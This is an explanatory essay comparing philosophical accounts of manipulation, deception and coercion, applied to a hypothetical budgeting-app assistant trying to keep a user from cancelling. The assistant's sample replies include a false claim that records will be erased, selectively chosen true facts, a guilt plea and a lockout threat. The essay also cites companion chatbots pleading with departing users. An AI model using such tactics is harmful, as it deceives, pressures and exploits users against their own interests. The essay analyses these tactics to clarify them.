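# AI manipulation, deception and coercion: how they differ and where they overlap

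## Four ways to influence a person

Manipulation, deception and coercion are ways of changing what people believe or do other than by giving them good reasons. A swindler is deceiving people, a robber is coercing them, and a relative who sulks until everyone gives in is manipulating them. Philosophers contrast all three with rational persuasion, which means influencing people with facts and arguments they can examine and reject. They developed these distinctions to describe how people influence each other. Chatbots and other AI systems now advise people, sell to them and keep them company, so the researchers who test such systems and the lawmakers who regulate them need the distinctions too. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), reports that most earlier research on how AI models influence people was about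 persuasion or deception, although much of the public and regulatory concern is about manipulation.

The swindler and the robber are easy to classify, but Noggle (2021) writes in *Manipulation in politics* that distinguishing manipulation from persuasion, coercion and physical force is generally both important and difficult. Comparing cases where only the kind of influence changes helps to tell them apart.

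### Maya and the budgeting app

Maya pays ten dollars a month for a budgeting app that also stores her tax records. Anyone who cancels can still log in and download old files. One evening Maya opens the chat window and tells the app's AI assistant that she wants to cancel. The company built this assistant to keep subscribers, and it might answer in any of these ways:

- It compares costs and benefits fairly: what she pays, which features she has used this year, which free apps would do the same work and which would not.
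- It tells her that cancelling will erase her records. This is false.
- It tells her that tax offices fine people who file late, that missing paperwork is a common cause of late filing, and that some former subscribers regretted leaving. All of it is true. The assistant selected it so that Maya would think cancelling is risky, and it leaves out that she can download her files in a minute.
- It says that it will be lonely without her.
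- It says that it will lock her out of her tax records unless she stays.

The lonely assistant is the least far-fetched of the five. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six popular companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of emotional support. They had a language model play the user in 1,200 conversations, exchanging a few messages with the chatbot before saying goodbye. In about four cases in ten, the chatbot answered the goodbye with an emotional tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or a hint that it had something more to tell. One sample line was "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." A budgeting app is a different product, but its user has also just announced a decision to leave, and the company also earns more if she stays.

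### What each reply acts on

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes two broad ways to influence a person's decision, by changing the person's options or by changing how the person understands them. In one example, a car-dealership manager wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer and that late hours will bring more commission, which changes how the team sees its situation. She can also offer overtime pay, which changes the situation itself. Susser and colleagues count both as persuasion, because she acts openly and the staff can still refuse. If she threatens to fire whoever goes home, she also changes the options, but leaves the staff only one acceptable choice.

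The assistant's fair comparison works like the manager's argument. It succeeds only if the reasons hold up when Maya thinks them over, and she can check every line against her bank statement. An honest discount, such as half price for three months, would resemble the overtime pay because it adds an option and leaves her no worse off for having heard the offer.

The false warning does not change Maya's options. Her records are safe and she can cancel at no cost, but the assistant has given her a false belief about her situation. This is deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. By this definition, an assistant that repeated an out-of-date help page would mislead Maya by mistake but would not deceive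 her. If Maya looked up the policy and disbelieved the warning, the assistant would have tried to deceive her and failed. The definition also doesn't require anyone to state a falsehood. A homeowner who packs a suitcase in view of a thief, to make the thief think the house will be empty, can deceive without speaking. The carefully chosen true facts could therefore count as deception too.

The word "intentionally" becomes a problem when the speaker is a machine. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that many definitions in this area rest on belief and intent, which are hard to apply to AI systems. In Maya's case, we can at least attribute the intention to the company, which wanted her to stay. If the assistant had arrived at the false warning by trial and error, without anyone at the company planning it, it would be much harder to say whose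 intention counts.

The lockout resembles the false warning, since in both cases the assistant tells Maya that she will lose the records if she leaves. But the false warning misdescribes what will happen, whereas in the lockout the company itself will cause the loss if she refuses, so her options really have become worse. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A chat assistant cannot use physical force, so the relevant kind is what Kiener calls volitional coercion, which arranges a person's situation so that she must do what the coercer wants in order to avoid harm. Susser and colleagues add the condition that no acceptable alternative remains. If Maya's tax return is due on Friday and the app holds the only copies of her records, she has little choice. If she has everything on a memory stick, the company is only putting pressure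 on her, meaning that it makes refusal unpleasant or burdensome but leaves her an acceptable way out. Whether a proposal counts as a threat at all depends on what she was entitled to before it was made. The assistant might also be bluffing, in which case the threat is itself a deception, and Maya gives in to avoid a loss that nobody could have imposed.

Someone who gives in to a real lockout may be thinking well. Ten dollars is little to pay for filing a tax return on time, and Maya could explain to a friend in one sentence why she kept the app. Susser and colleagues stress that coercion leaves the victim's capacity to decide intact and even relies on it, because a person who could not understand the threat would have no reason to comply.

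The plea of loneliness, by contrast, changes neither the price nor the safety of the records, and it involves no threat. But it brings guilt into a decision about budgeting software, where guilt should play no part. Many later writers start from a contrast drawn by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options, as coercion does, but instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals."

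Raz's contrast is a useful starting point, but some tactics fall on both sides of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists threatening to withdraw friendship or sulk among everyday manipulative tactics, and such a threat changes a person's options as well as playing on her feelings. The plea can also involve deception. If Maya believes that the software will sit alone missing her, and the company knows that it won't, the company has deceived her into feeling guilty. But she can feel guilty without believing it, just as people feel sorry for characters in films without forming any false belief about the actors.

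As a working definition, manipulation is influence that works by making a person decide badly or by exploiting a weakness in how they decide. Philosophers dispute almost every part of this. Some say that manipulation bypasses reason, others that it is a kind of trickery or a kind of pressure, and a minority doubt that any definition can cover all the cases. They disagree even about the plea. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be hidden, so a guilt trip does not manipulate Maya if she recognises it as one. On their view, if she stays, she has simply acted on a bad reason. But guilt trips are among the first examples of manipulation that most people would give.

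Companies also influence customers through the layout of a screen. Suppose the cancellation page shows "Pause for a month" at the top in large type, with "Cancel" one line below. Nothing on the page is false, and either choice takes one tap. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call this a nudge. A nudge changes how options are presented in a way that steers people predictably, without removing options or significantly changing their economic incentives. Their stock example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food within easy reach. *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) notes that Thaler and Sunstein also require a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid." A cancellation page that made Maya telephone during office hours would fail that condition. Sunstein calls deliberately added difficulty of this kind "sludge."

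A nudge may or may not be manipulative. A label that tells shoppers how much sugar a drink contains mostly helps them think. Patients agree to an operation more readily when they hear that it has a 90% survival rate than when they hear that it has a 10% death rate, so a surgeon who chooses the first wording for that reason is relying on a quirk of judgment. People still disagree about which nudges are manipulative, largely because they disagree about which psychological mechanisms are fair to use.

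The meaning of "persuasion" varies by author. Susser and colleagues reserve it for rational persuasion and call the whole family "influence." AI researchers often use it more broadly. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), the source of Akbulut and colleagues' definitions, persuasion covers rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two, and deception is a special case of manipulation. In that scheme, the false warning about Maya's records is deception, manipulation and persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* justifies the broad usage on practical grounds, because a person or an AI system told to change someone's mind in an experiment will probably mix honest arguments with tricks, and the experimenters need a word for the mixture. But readers of a headline that calls an AI model "highly persuasive"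 can't tell whether the model argued well, made people feel guilty, or both.

### Why the label matters

If Maya stays, the company gets its ten dollars whichever reply it used, but her grounds for complaint differ. After the false warning, she could complain that she based her decision on something untrue. After the lockout, she understood everything but had no decent way to refuse. After the plea, she had the facts and the freedom to leave, but something interfered with how she used them. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein identifies two separate problems with manipulation like this. It fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and it may also lead them to choices that serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own.

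An investigator would also need different evidence for deception, coercion and manipulation. To establish deception, she would compare what the assistant said or implied with the facts, and ask what the assistant or its makers took to be true. To establish coercion, she would compare Maya's options before and after the message. Manipulation is harder to establish because the transcript may contain no falsehood and the contract may contain no new penalty. The investigator would have to find out how Maya reached her decision and then judge whether that was a bad way to reach it. That judgment requires a standard for good decision-making, and the rival definitions of manipulation disagree about the standard.

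Remedies differ in the same way. Correcting a false warning can undo much of its harm if the correction reaches Maya before she acts. A correction doesn't help with a lockout, because she needs her files back and a way out of the renewed subscription. Kiener explains that coercion can invalidate consent and can reduce the blame a person deserves for what she did under threat, though not every threat is serious enough. For example, a threat to break someone's windows may be a wrongful interference, but a contract signed under that threat may still be valid because the person might have had another way out or could claim compensation afterwards. The position on manipulation is less settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation reports that medical ethicists widely accept that manipulated consent is invalid, but agree far less on which influences are manipulative. It is also unclear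 what to tell Maya, since she may already know that the assistant was playing on her guilt.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from the changed belief or act. On their account, manipulation always does process harm, but it does outcome harm only if it works and the change is bad for the person. Suppose the plea keeps Maya subscribed and the app then catches a billing error worth three hundred dollars. She is better off, but the company still played on her guilt to keep her. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* observes that rational persuasion can also end in harm, for instance when the person lacks some important piece of information.

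### Two questions about manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation separates two questions. The identification question is which influences are manipulative, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. People can easily assume that answering one settles the other, because "you manipulated me" is both a description and an accusation in ordinary speech.

In the encyclopedia's own example, an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to learn where she has hidden a bomb. He clearly seems to manipulate her, but he also seems justified, so calling an act manipulation does not settle whether it is wrong. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation is always a reason against an act but that other considerations can outweigh it, while others conclude that in some cases it is no reason against the act at all. Few define manipulation as wrongful,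 the way one might define murder as wrongful homicide. Under such a definition, nobody could decide whether the assistant manipulated Maya without first deciding whether it wronged her.

The identification and evaluation questions constrain each other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong. Then, coercion aside, rational persuasion would be the only legitimate way to influence another person, and a good deal of ordinary kindness and charm would be wrong. Most people would rather give up one of the two claims. The main subject here is identification, and evaluation comes in where a proposed definition has consequences like these.

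## What manipulation is

Philosophers mostly test definitions of manipulation on examples. A definition is too narrow if it excludes something almost everyone would call manipulation, and too broad if it includes something almost nobody would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans and has run out of good arguments. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his idea, make her feel guilty, nag her, tell her that her friends will look down on her, or undermine her confidence in her own judgment. People would ordinarily call any of these manipulation. But exaggeration works by misleading Tonya and nagging works by wearing her down, so a definition that fits one tends to miss the other.

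Jongepier and Klenk (2022) warn in *Online Manipulation: Charting the Field* that this method may rely on the judgments of philosophers from rich, educated Western societies, and that other people might sort the examples differently. So if a definition conflicts with those judgments in one odd case, that is weak evidence against it, but missing a whole family of everyday tactics is a more serious failure.

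### Bypassing reason

Cohen (2025) says in *An Elusive Concept* that the most popular idea in the literature is that manipulation either bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making. The clearest example of bypassing is subliminal advertising as people often imagine it, where a message too brief to notice makes cinema-goers buy a Coke without thinking. That would plainly be manipulation, but real techniques almost certainly have no such power, and Irving's don't either. Tonya goes on deliberating while he flatters and nags her, just as Maya thinks about the false warning before she acts on it. Taken literally, the definition leaves out nearly all the manipulation people meet in ordinary life.

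A looser reading counts any influence that works by something other than reasons as manipulation. This covers guilt trips and charm, but also Cohen's examples of smiling at a clerk and dressing up for a job interview. Interview clothes are poor evidence of what an applicant is usually like, yet it would be strange to call wearing them manipulation. The reading also seems to cover showing a smoker photographs of diseased lungs, which may tell them nothing new, and appealing to the Golden Rule, which asks the listener to imagine a feeling.

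A defender of the definition can answer that emotions are often sensible responses to facts, so a smoker who is frightened by the photograph is reasoning well. That seems right, but the defender then has to say which appeals to emotion are fair and which are manipulative, and the definition was supposed to settle that.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues focus on awareness rather than rationality. They define manipulation as covert influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. In one of their examples, someone loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first version, her friends parade fine martinis in front of her until she gives in. In the second, friends who know she worries about her weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober without suspecting a plan.

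On their view, only the second group of friends manipulated her, even though they led her to the better decision. She could see what the first group was doing, so she could weigh it or guard against it. The second group steered her for a purpose she knew nothing about, and she would feel played if she found out. The account also fits gaslighting and the exploitation of framing effects, such as the surgeon's choice between citing survival rates and death rates.

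Sunstein has objected that it is hard to say exactly what must be hidden. Graphic warnings on cigarette packets work partly through disgust, and few smokers could describe the psychology, so it is unclear whether the government would have to print an explanation next to the picture. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reliable assumptions about why things are the way they are, and anyone can guess that health officials put the picture there to discourage smoking. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid the officials, hoping to drive smokers to drink, the influence would have been hidden in the sense that matters.

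This is a good answer, and it also applies to Maya. She can assume that the company wants her money, and she will read the assistant's messages with that in mind. But she has no reason to suspect that a list of true facts about tax fines leaves out the one fact that makes them irrelevant.

Obvious tactics are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. The philosopher Anne Barnhill points out that people can know someone is guilt-tripping them, feel guilty anyway, and act on the guilt. Susser and colleagues reply that this isn't manipulation. In their view, if the target can't resist the guilt, the other person has coerced her. If she can resist but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason, but the decision is still her own.

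Neither half of the dilemma is convincing. Coercion, as they describe it themselves, takes away a person's acceptable alternatives and leaves her ability to decide intact. Irresistible guilt does the reverse. As for the other half, getting someone to act on a bad reason is close to what several rival accounts mean by manipulation, so it can't simply be offered as the alternative to it. Jongepier and Klenk add that people complain about manipulative advertisements they have noticed, and the complaint would be a confusion if noticing an influence were enough to stop it being manipulative. They suggest that a defender could require only that the manipulator *intend* the influence to stay hidden. This takes care of the clumsy advertiser, though not of the teenager. (Some writers ask only that the manipulator's purpose be hidden, which brings manipulation closer to deception.)

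The restriction affects which practices count as manipulation. Uber has sent messages to drivers who try to log off, telling them how close they are to an arbitrary earnings figure. Susser and colleagues agree that this exploits people's attachment to goals, but they conclude that it isn't manipulative, because the message is neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would start to worry if Uber secretly timed the messages for when a driver had unpaid bills.

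### Awareness and assent

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. They are interested in systems that learn to manipulate people even though no designer intended it, and they discuss incentives, intent, covertness and harm as possible parts of a definition. They argue that covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They classify influence that a person is aware of as persuasion if she meaningfully assents to it and as coercion if she does not. Manipulation is then influence she is unaware of, and deception is a special case of it.

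The rule is attractive because it requires only two facts about the person and no theory of good reasoning. But it is hard to apply if Maya recognises the assistant's plea that it will be lonely as a trick for keeping customers, feels a pang anyway, and keeps the subscription. Under the rule, the assistant did not manipulate her, because she was aware of the influence. Whether the assistant persuaded or coerced her depends on what "assent" means.

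If assenting means going along, Maya assented, and the plea belongs in the same class as the fair comparison of costs and benefits. If it means approving of being influenced in this way, she didn't assent, and by the rule the assistant coerced her. But Carroll and colleagues adopt a definition of coercion in which the coercer leaves only one acceptable choice, and Maya had two, since her files were safe and she could have left with one tap. The obvious fix is to add a fourth class for influence that a person notices and does not welcome but could still refuse. That class would hold most guilt trips and most nagging. To use it, an investigator would have to examine the person's options as well as her awareness and assent, which would make the rule much less simple.

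The rule can also be too broad. Carroll and colleagues ask what a person has to be unaware of for influence to be covert: how the system makes its decisions, how its developers trained it, or that a system is operating at all. Hardly anyone understands how a recommender system picks the next video, so on a strict reading most of its influence would be covert. So would the influence of a program that puts maths exercises in the order that helps pupils learn fastest. They use a program of this kind to show that influencing people is sometimes a system's purpose, and they note that a person can consent to such influence in general terms, for example by asking a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. They offer the rule while listing the problems with each element of a definition, and it works better as a first question than as a test.

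### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) begins with eight cases, including a swindler who poses as a police officer, Iago working on Othello, Satan tempting Christ to break his fast, and an adult who sulks until a friend gives in. Noggle proposes that in most of them someone tries to lead the victim astray. A manipulator can pull three "levers", belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters most in it. Acting manipulatively means trying to move someone further from these ideals, so a guilt trip can be manipulative even if the target sees through it.

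Because the account includes attention and relevance, it also covers manipulation that involves no false statements. Iago draws Othello's attention to red herrings, which can be true. A charity that collects for a good cause but doesn't mention that most of the money pays for salaries and overheads misleads donors by omission. The assistant uses both techniques when it selects facts about tax fines.

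Sulking fits as well. In Noggle's example, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. Hansel chose last time, and now he sulks because Gretel wants Lebanese food and he wants Chinese. He is trying to make his preference weigh more with her than it should on an evening when the choice is hers. He isn't trying to give her a false belief, since she already knows what he wants. He is still manipulating her even if she sees what he is doing, and the same goes for Maya and the plea.

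Claudia Mills describes a manipulator as offering "bad reasons, disguised as good." Barnhill follows Noggle but adds that the influence should be of a kind that usually goes against the target's interests, or probably does in the circumstances.

They also disagree about whose standards count. For Noggle and Mills, an influence is manipulative if the influencer regards the belief, emotion or reason as faulty. Suppose a hypochondriac sincerely believes that a friend's harmless mole is deadly and frightens her into seeing a surgeon. On their view this is not manipulation, just as an honest mistake is not a lie. Jason Hanna prefers an objective standard, by which the friend's fear is unfitting whatever the hypochondriac believes, and Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point. The two standards agree about Maya's assistant if we treat the company's view as the influencer's,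 because nobody at the company thinks that customers owe a budgeting app their companionship.

Noggle's account and the covert-influence account conflict directly over temptation. Noggle counts tempting someone as manipulation because it makes her want most what she herself thinks she shouldn't do. Susser and colleagues say that friends who tempt someone with martinis are not manipulating her. The disagreement seems hard to settle because each side relies on a judgment about the case that the other doesn't share.

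Pressure is a harder case for the trickery account. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats what he has made. If he means it, she has no false belief, her alarm is fitting, and eating a bad lunch to prevent an injury is reasonable. Mark's threat, if real, is a very good reason to eat, whereas Hansel's sulk was no reason to change restaurants. It is therefore harder to say of Mark, as we could of Hansel, that he gives his own wishes too much weight in the other person's thinking. Peer pressure often works the same way, because a teenager who fears losing his friends may be right.

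Klenk also uses a case from Moti Gorin. A politician who does not care about the environment learns that voters do, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. Klenk and Gorin think she manipulates the voters, although she has led them to true conclusions by sound arguments. A defender of the trickery account could reply that the voters also falsely believe she cares. Klenk considers a related answer, that the voters broke a rule against acting on insincere influence. He objects that this is nearly circular, because it would define manipulation as getting someone to break a rule against being manipulated. Pointing to the voters' false belief avoids that objection, and seems a sufficient defence when the politician pretends to care. If she only gives the arguments and says nothing about herself, many people would call her cynical but not manipulative.

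### Interference with reasons

Gorin's own proposal is designed to cover the politician's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes it as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", and it allows that the target may be reasoning perfectly well. The politician's arguments are good, but she chose them because they win votes, and she would have argued for coal in a mining district.

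Massimo Renzo (2025) places the failure in the target. A manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons for action, so that she falls short. She may do something she has no good reason to do, or she may do the right thing for the wrong reason. The second happens in the version of Maya's story where the plea keeps her subscribed and the app then saves her three hundred dollars, because guilt was the wrong reason to stay. Renzo argues that manipulators use a person's reason rather than bypass it, as Iago does when he lets Othello work out for himself what the handkerchief must mean.

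Accounts of this kind overlap heavily with the trickery account, because someone with a false belief or an unfitting emotion will usually respond badly to her reasons. They can also cover cases where no single mental state is at fault. For example, a salesman might keep a customer talking until she is too tired to compare prices. She may have no false beliefs or unfitting emotions. The reasons account covers her as it stands, but the trickery account needs an addition to cover people whose resistance has worn down. Michael Cholbi has suggested adding that the victim forms a faulty intention, which doesn't reflect what she values.

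A definition of manipulation that appeals to reasons has to specify which reasons count. A person's reasons can depend on facts she doesn't know, her beliefs, her interests, or her moral obligations. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who uses a manipulative tactic to keep her from returning. Given her interests and her settled decision, Irving is helping her do what she has most reason to do, but he may be interfering with how she comes to do it. Renzo's clause about the wrong reason partly answers the question, since it allows that Irving can manipulate Tonya towards the right choice. It doesn't specify what the right reason would have been, or whether vividly reminding her of past beatings would be manipulation or an honest way of presenting that reason.

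Carola's case is also a problem here, because Mark gives her a new reason by threatening to hurt himself, and she responds to it correctly.

### Pressure

Some philosophers treat manipulation as a form of pressure. In an influential 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but she takes it because refusing is awkward and she wants to stay on good terms with him. The doctor hasn't rationally persuaded her, and he hasn't coerced her either, because standing up to him would be difficult but not overwhelmingly so. They call such in-between cases manipulation. Other writers place manipulation on a scale from simple requests to outright compulsion.

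If manipulation is pressure short of coercion, its central examples are nagging, peer pressure, sulking and emotional blackmail, whether or not the target notices them. This account doesn't cover Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello, or a conjuror's misdirection, or the assistant's selected facts. Few people, however, hold that all manipulation is pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that most philosophers who defend the pressure account claim only that such pressure is one way to manipulate someone.

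Even the modest claim is too strong. A library that fines people for late books and a landlord who keeps a deposit against damage both put pressure on people without manipulating them. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver suggest a narrower definition, in which an influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince the other person in good faith and instead presses, in a calculated way, on "manipulable features" of her motivation. By this definition, the library fine isn't manipulative, though the disapproving doctor may be. But the definition relies on the idea of a manipulable feature, which is hard to explain without already knowing what manipulation is.

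### Joining trickery and pressure

The simplest way to cover both kinds of tactic is to join them with an "or", as Joel Rudinow did in 1978 in one of the first philosophical papers on manipulation. Rudinow first listed deception, pressure, and playing on a supposed weakness, but then decided that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that is supposed to make the target unable to resist. The final definition therefore has two parts, deception or "playing upon a supposed weakness." It excludes the library fine, because a general penalty doesn't depend on anyone's particular weakness. It includes the teenager's nagging if the teenager is counting on a parent who can't stand the noise.

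This account covers the examples better than the earlier ones. The usual objection is that it doesn't explain why deceiving someone and playing on a weakness should count as the same kind of thing. Perhaps they aren't, and English just uses one word for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia advises accepting that conclusion only reluctantly, after a serious search for something they have in common.

Another of Rudinow's examples is a problem for almost every theorist. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who brings him in and asks the hospital to admit him. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him. He has tricked the officer, and he seems to have manipulated the psychiatrist too, without affecting her beliefs or feelings. Noggle would rather call this "maneuvering", and compares it to herding cattle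 as opposed to riding a horse. Mills also reserves "manipulation" for changes inside a person's mind.

Patricia Greenspan holds that cases of manipulation seem to have "a foot in both" coercion and deception without fitting squarely into either. Many real cases look like this. Teenagers who push a friend to smoke may exaggerate how much everyone will despise him if he doesn't. A companion app told a departing user "I exist solely for you," which both misdescribed the software and made leaving unpleasant. But peer pressure without any exaggeration would still be manipulation, and so would misdirection without any pressure. Greenspan could reply that the view only describes what manipulation is typically like. That is plausible, but it means the view can't serve as a definition.

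Marcia Baron looks for the common element in the manipulator's character. She describes manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a readiness to steer other people too much or in the wrong ways. The opposite vice is steering them too little, such as failing to stop a drunk friend from driving home. But people can overdo influence without manipulating anyone. A man who keeps presenting sound arguments to somebody who has asked him to stop is annoying, but he isn't manipulative. Klenk also starts from the influencer, and defines manipulation as carelessness about whether one's method of influence shows people reasons.

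Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) is the most developed attempt at a unified account. It defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, as in the 1996 account. The book's new claim is that in pressure, the mistake lies in the choice. The person acts against their own judgment of what is best, which philosophers call *akrasia*, or weakness of will. For example, after three weeks of nagging, a parent buys her ten-year-old a phone to get some peace, though she still thinks the child shouldn't have one.

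Under this theory, ordinary incentives and serious threats are not manipulation, because responding to them is not a mistake. A person makes no mistake by returning a library book on time to avoid a fine, or by handing a wallet to an armed robber.

Critics doubt that manipulative pressure always works through weakness of will. Suppose the parent sensibly concludes that an end to the nagging is worth the price of a phone. She acts on her best judgment, so on Noggle's account the child has not manipulated her, even though the child behaved exactly as before. The same goes for Carola, who eats the lunch because she has weighed up the threat. Noggle could consistently reply that the child has only made refusing more unpleasant, which is closer to coercion or hard bargaining. But then one campaign of nagging could be manipulation and an identical one not, and nobody could tell which was which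 without knowing what the parent privately thought. This is a real problem for anyone who has only a transcript to go on. Noggle also writes, in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation, that it "remains to be seen" whether the claim about weakness of will is going to convince people.

### A cluster with no sharp boundary

Cohen takes the many counterexamples as a sign that manipulation has no definition. Felicia Ackerman made a similar point in 1995. She listed features that people associate with manipulation, such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and playing on non-rational impulses, and argued that no single one is necessary or sufficient. Cohen develops this into a theory that manipulation is a cluster concept, meaning that we recognise new cases by how closely they resemble the clearest ones.

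A metaphor that Cohen calls "mechanification" unites the cluster. Seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing someone operate a person as if she were a machine. The metaphor fits better when the influencer intends to work on the person in this way, gets inside her head, and exploits her psychological weak points. It also fits better when the influence is not transparent, has effects she doesn't want, and departs from what one would expect in the situation. Most of these features come in degrees, so manipulation does too.

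The plea to Maya scores high on several of them. It plays on guilt, and people don't expect budgeting software to say it is lonely, but the plea is fairly transparent. The selected facts are much less transparent, though they rely less on her emotions. Cohen doesn't have to say which is the truer case of manipulation. The theory also predicts that each definition will fit some clear cases and fail on others, which is what has happened.

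Cohen's theory may be too accommodating. If no feature is required and none has a fixed weight, two people can agree on all the facts of a borderline case and still disagree about whether it is manipulation, and the theory gives no way to show that either is wrong. Cohen also applies the term broadly, describing an ordinary morning in which an alarm clock set ten minutes fast, a white pigment in toothpaste and a cheerful greeting to a grouchy landlord all count as manipulation. Cohen then argues that manipulation isn't typically bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that people usually call something manipulation to criticize it, and a concept this broad can't serve that purpose.

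One reply is that vague concepts are often useful. Jongepier and Klenk borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study without an exact definition. An investigator who has to rule on a borderline case needs more than a vague concept. Barnhill suggests identifying the particular feature of the influence that bothers people and asking whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Sunstein thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against manipulation.

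The debate between the two newest theories continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a special issue for September 2026 in which Noggle and Cohen each set out a position and reply to the other. Comments from four more philosophers are due to follow in March 2027.

### The accounts applied to Maya

The table applies each account to the assistant's five replies: the fair comparison, the false warning, the selected truths, the plea of loneliness and the lockout, assuming that the company knows the records are safe and that the software feels nothing. In a "weak lockout", Maya has copies of her records and could refuse. If she has no copies and her tax return is due, the lockout is coercion. Where an entry depends on another fact about Maya or the company, the table gives the condition. The accounts disagree most about the plea.

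| Account | Does deception fall inside manipulation? | Does coercion fall outside it? | Which replies are manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken literally | No, the victim still deliberates | Yes | None |
| Covert influence: Susser and colleagues | Nearly always | Yes | False warning; selected truths; plea only if she doesn't recognise the tactic |
| Awareness and assent: Carroll and colleagues | Yes | Yes | False warning; selected truths; plea only if she is unaware of the influence |
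| Trickery: Noggle in 1996, Mills, Barnhill | Yes | Yes, if the threat is real | False warning; selected truths; plea |
| Interference with reasons: Gorin, Renzo | Yes, if it makes her respond badly to her reasons | Yes, a real threat gives her a real reason | False warning; selected truths; plea; for Gorin perhaps even the fair comparison, if the company chose it only because it keeps customers |
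| Pressure, taken alone | No | Yes, as stronger pressure | Plea; weak lockout |
| Deception or playing on a weakness: Rudinow | Yes | Yes, unless the threat is aimed at a personal weakness | False warning; selected truths; plea and weak lockout if aimed at a supposed weakness |
| Hybrid of coercion and deception: Greenspan | Only in combination with pressure | Yes, unless deception is mixed in | Plea if she also believes it; a lockout that is a bluff |
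| Inducing a mistake: Noggle in 2025 | Yes | Yes, if giving in is no mistake | False warning; selected truths; plea; weak lockout if she gives in against her own judgment |
| Cluster concept: Cohen | Partly, with no sharp line | Mostly, with no sharp line | A matter of degree: plea and selected truths high, fair comparison low |

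## Deception, and whether all manipulation is deceptive

Most accounts in the table count deception as a kind of manipulation. A few philosophers have defended the reverse, that all manipulation is deception. Testing either claim requires an exact definition of deception, and technical researchers often work without one. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, 2026) report that 39% of the 18 papers they reviewed on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

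### Lies, mistakes and misleading truths

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, which *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2018) takes as typical, is broader in two ways. First, it includes causing someone to keep believing a falsehood, so a car salesman who confirms a buyer's mistaken belief deceives him. Second, the deceiver need not believe the claim is false, as long as he doesn't believe it is true. A salesman who has no idea whether a car has been in an accident, and tells the buyer that it hasn't, deceives the buyer if it has.

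Lying and deception overlap, but each can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one definition of lying traditional: making a statement you believe to be false to another person, with the intention that they believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him. The prisoner lied, but he didn't deceive them about the hiding place. A lie also doesn't have to be believed, whereas deception has to succeed. Someone can deceive without lying by wearing a wedding ring to seem married, because wearing a ring is not making a statement.

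An honest error is neither a lie nor a deception. For example, a man may sincerely but wrongly tell an ally that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies the same distinctions to AI systems, and adds that falsehoods in jokes, fiction and role play are not lies. That exception covers much of what chatbots produce, since people often ask them to play a character.

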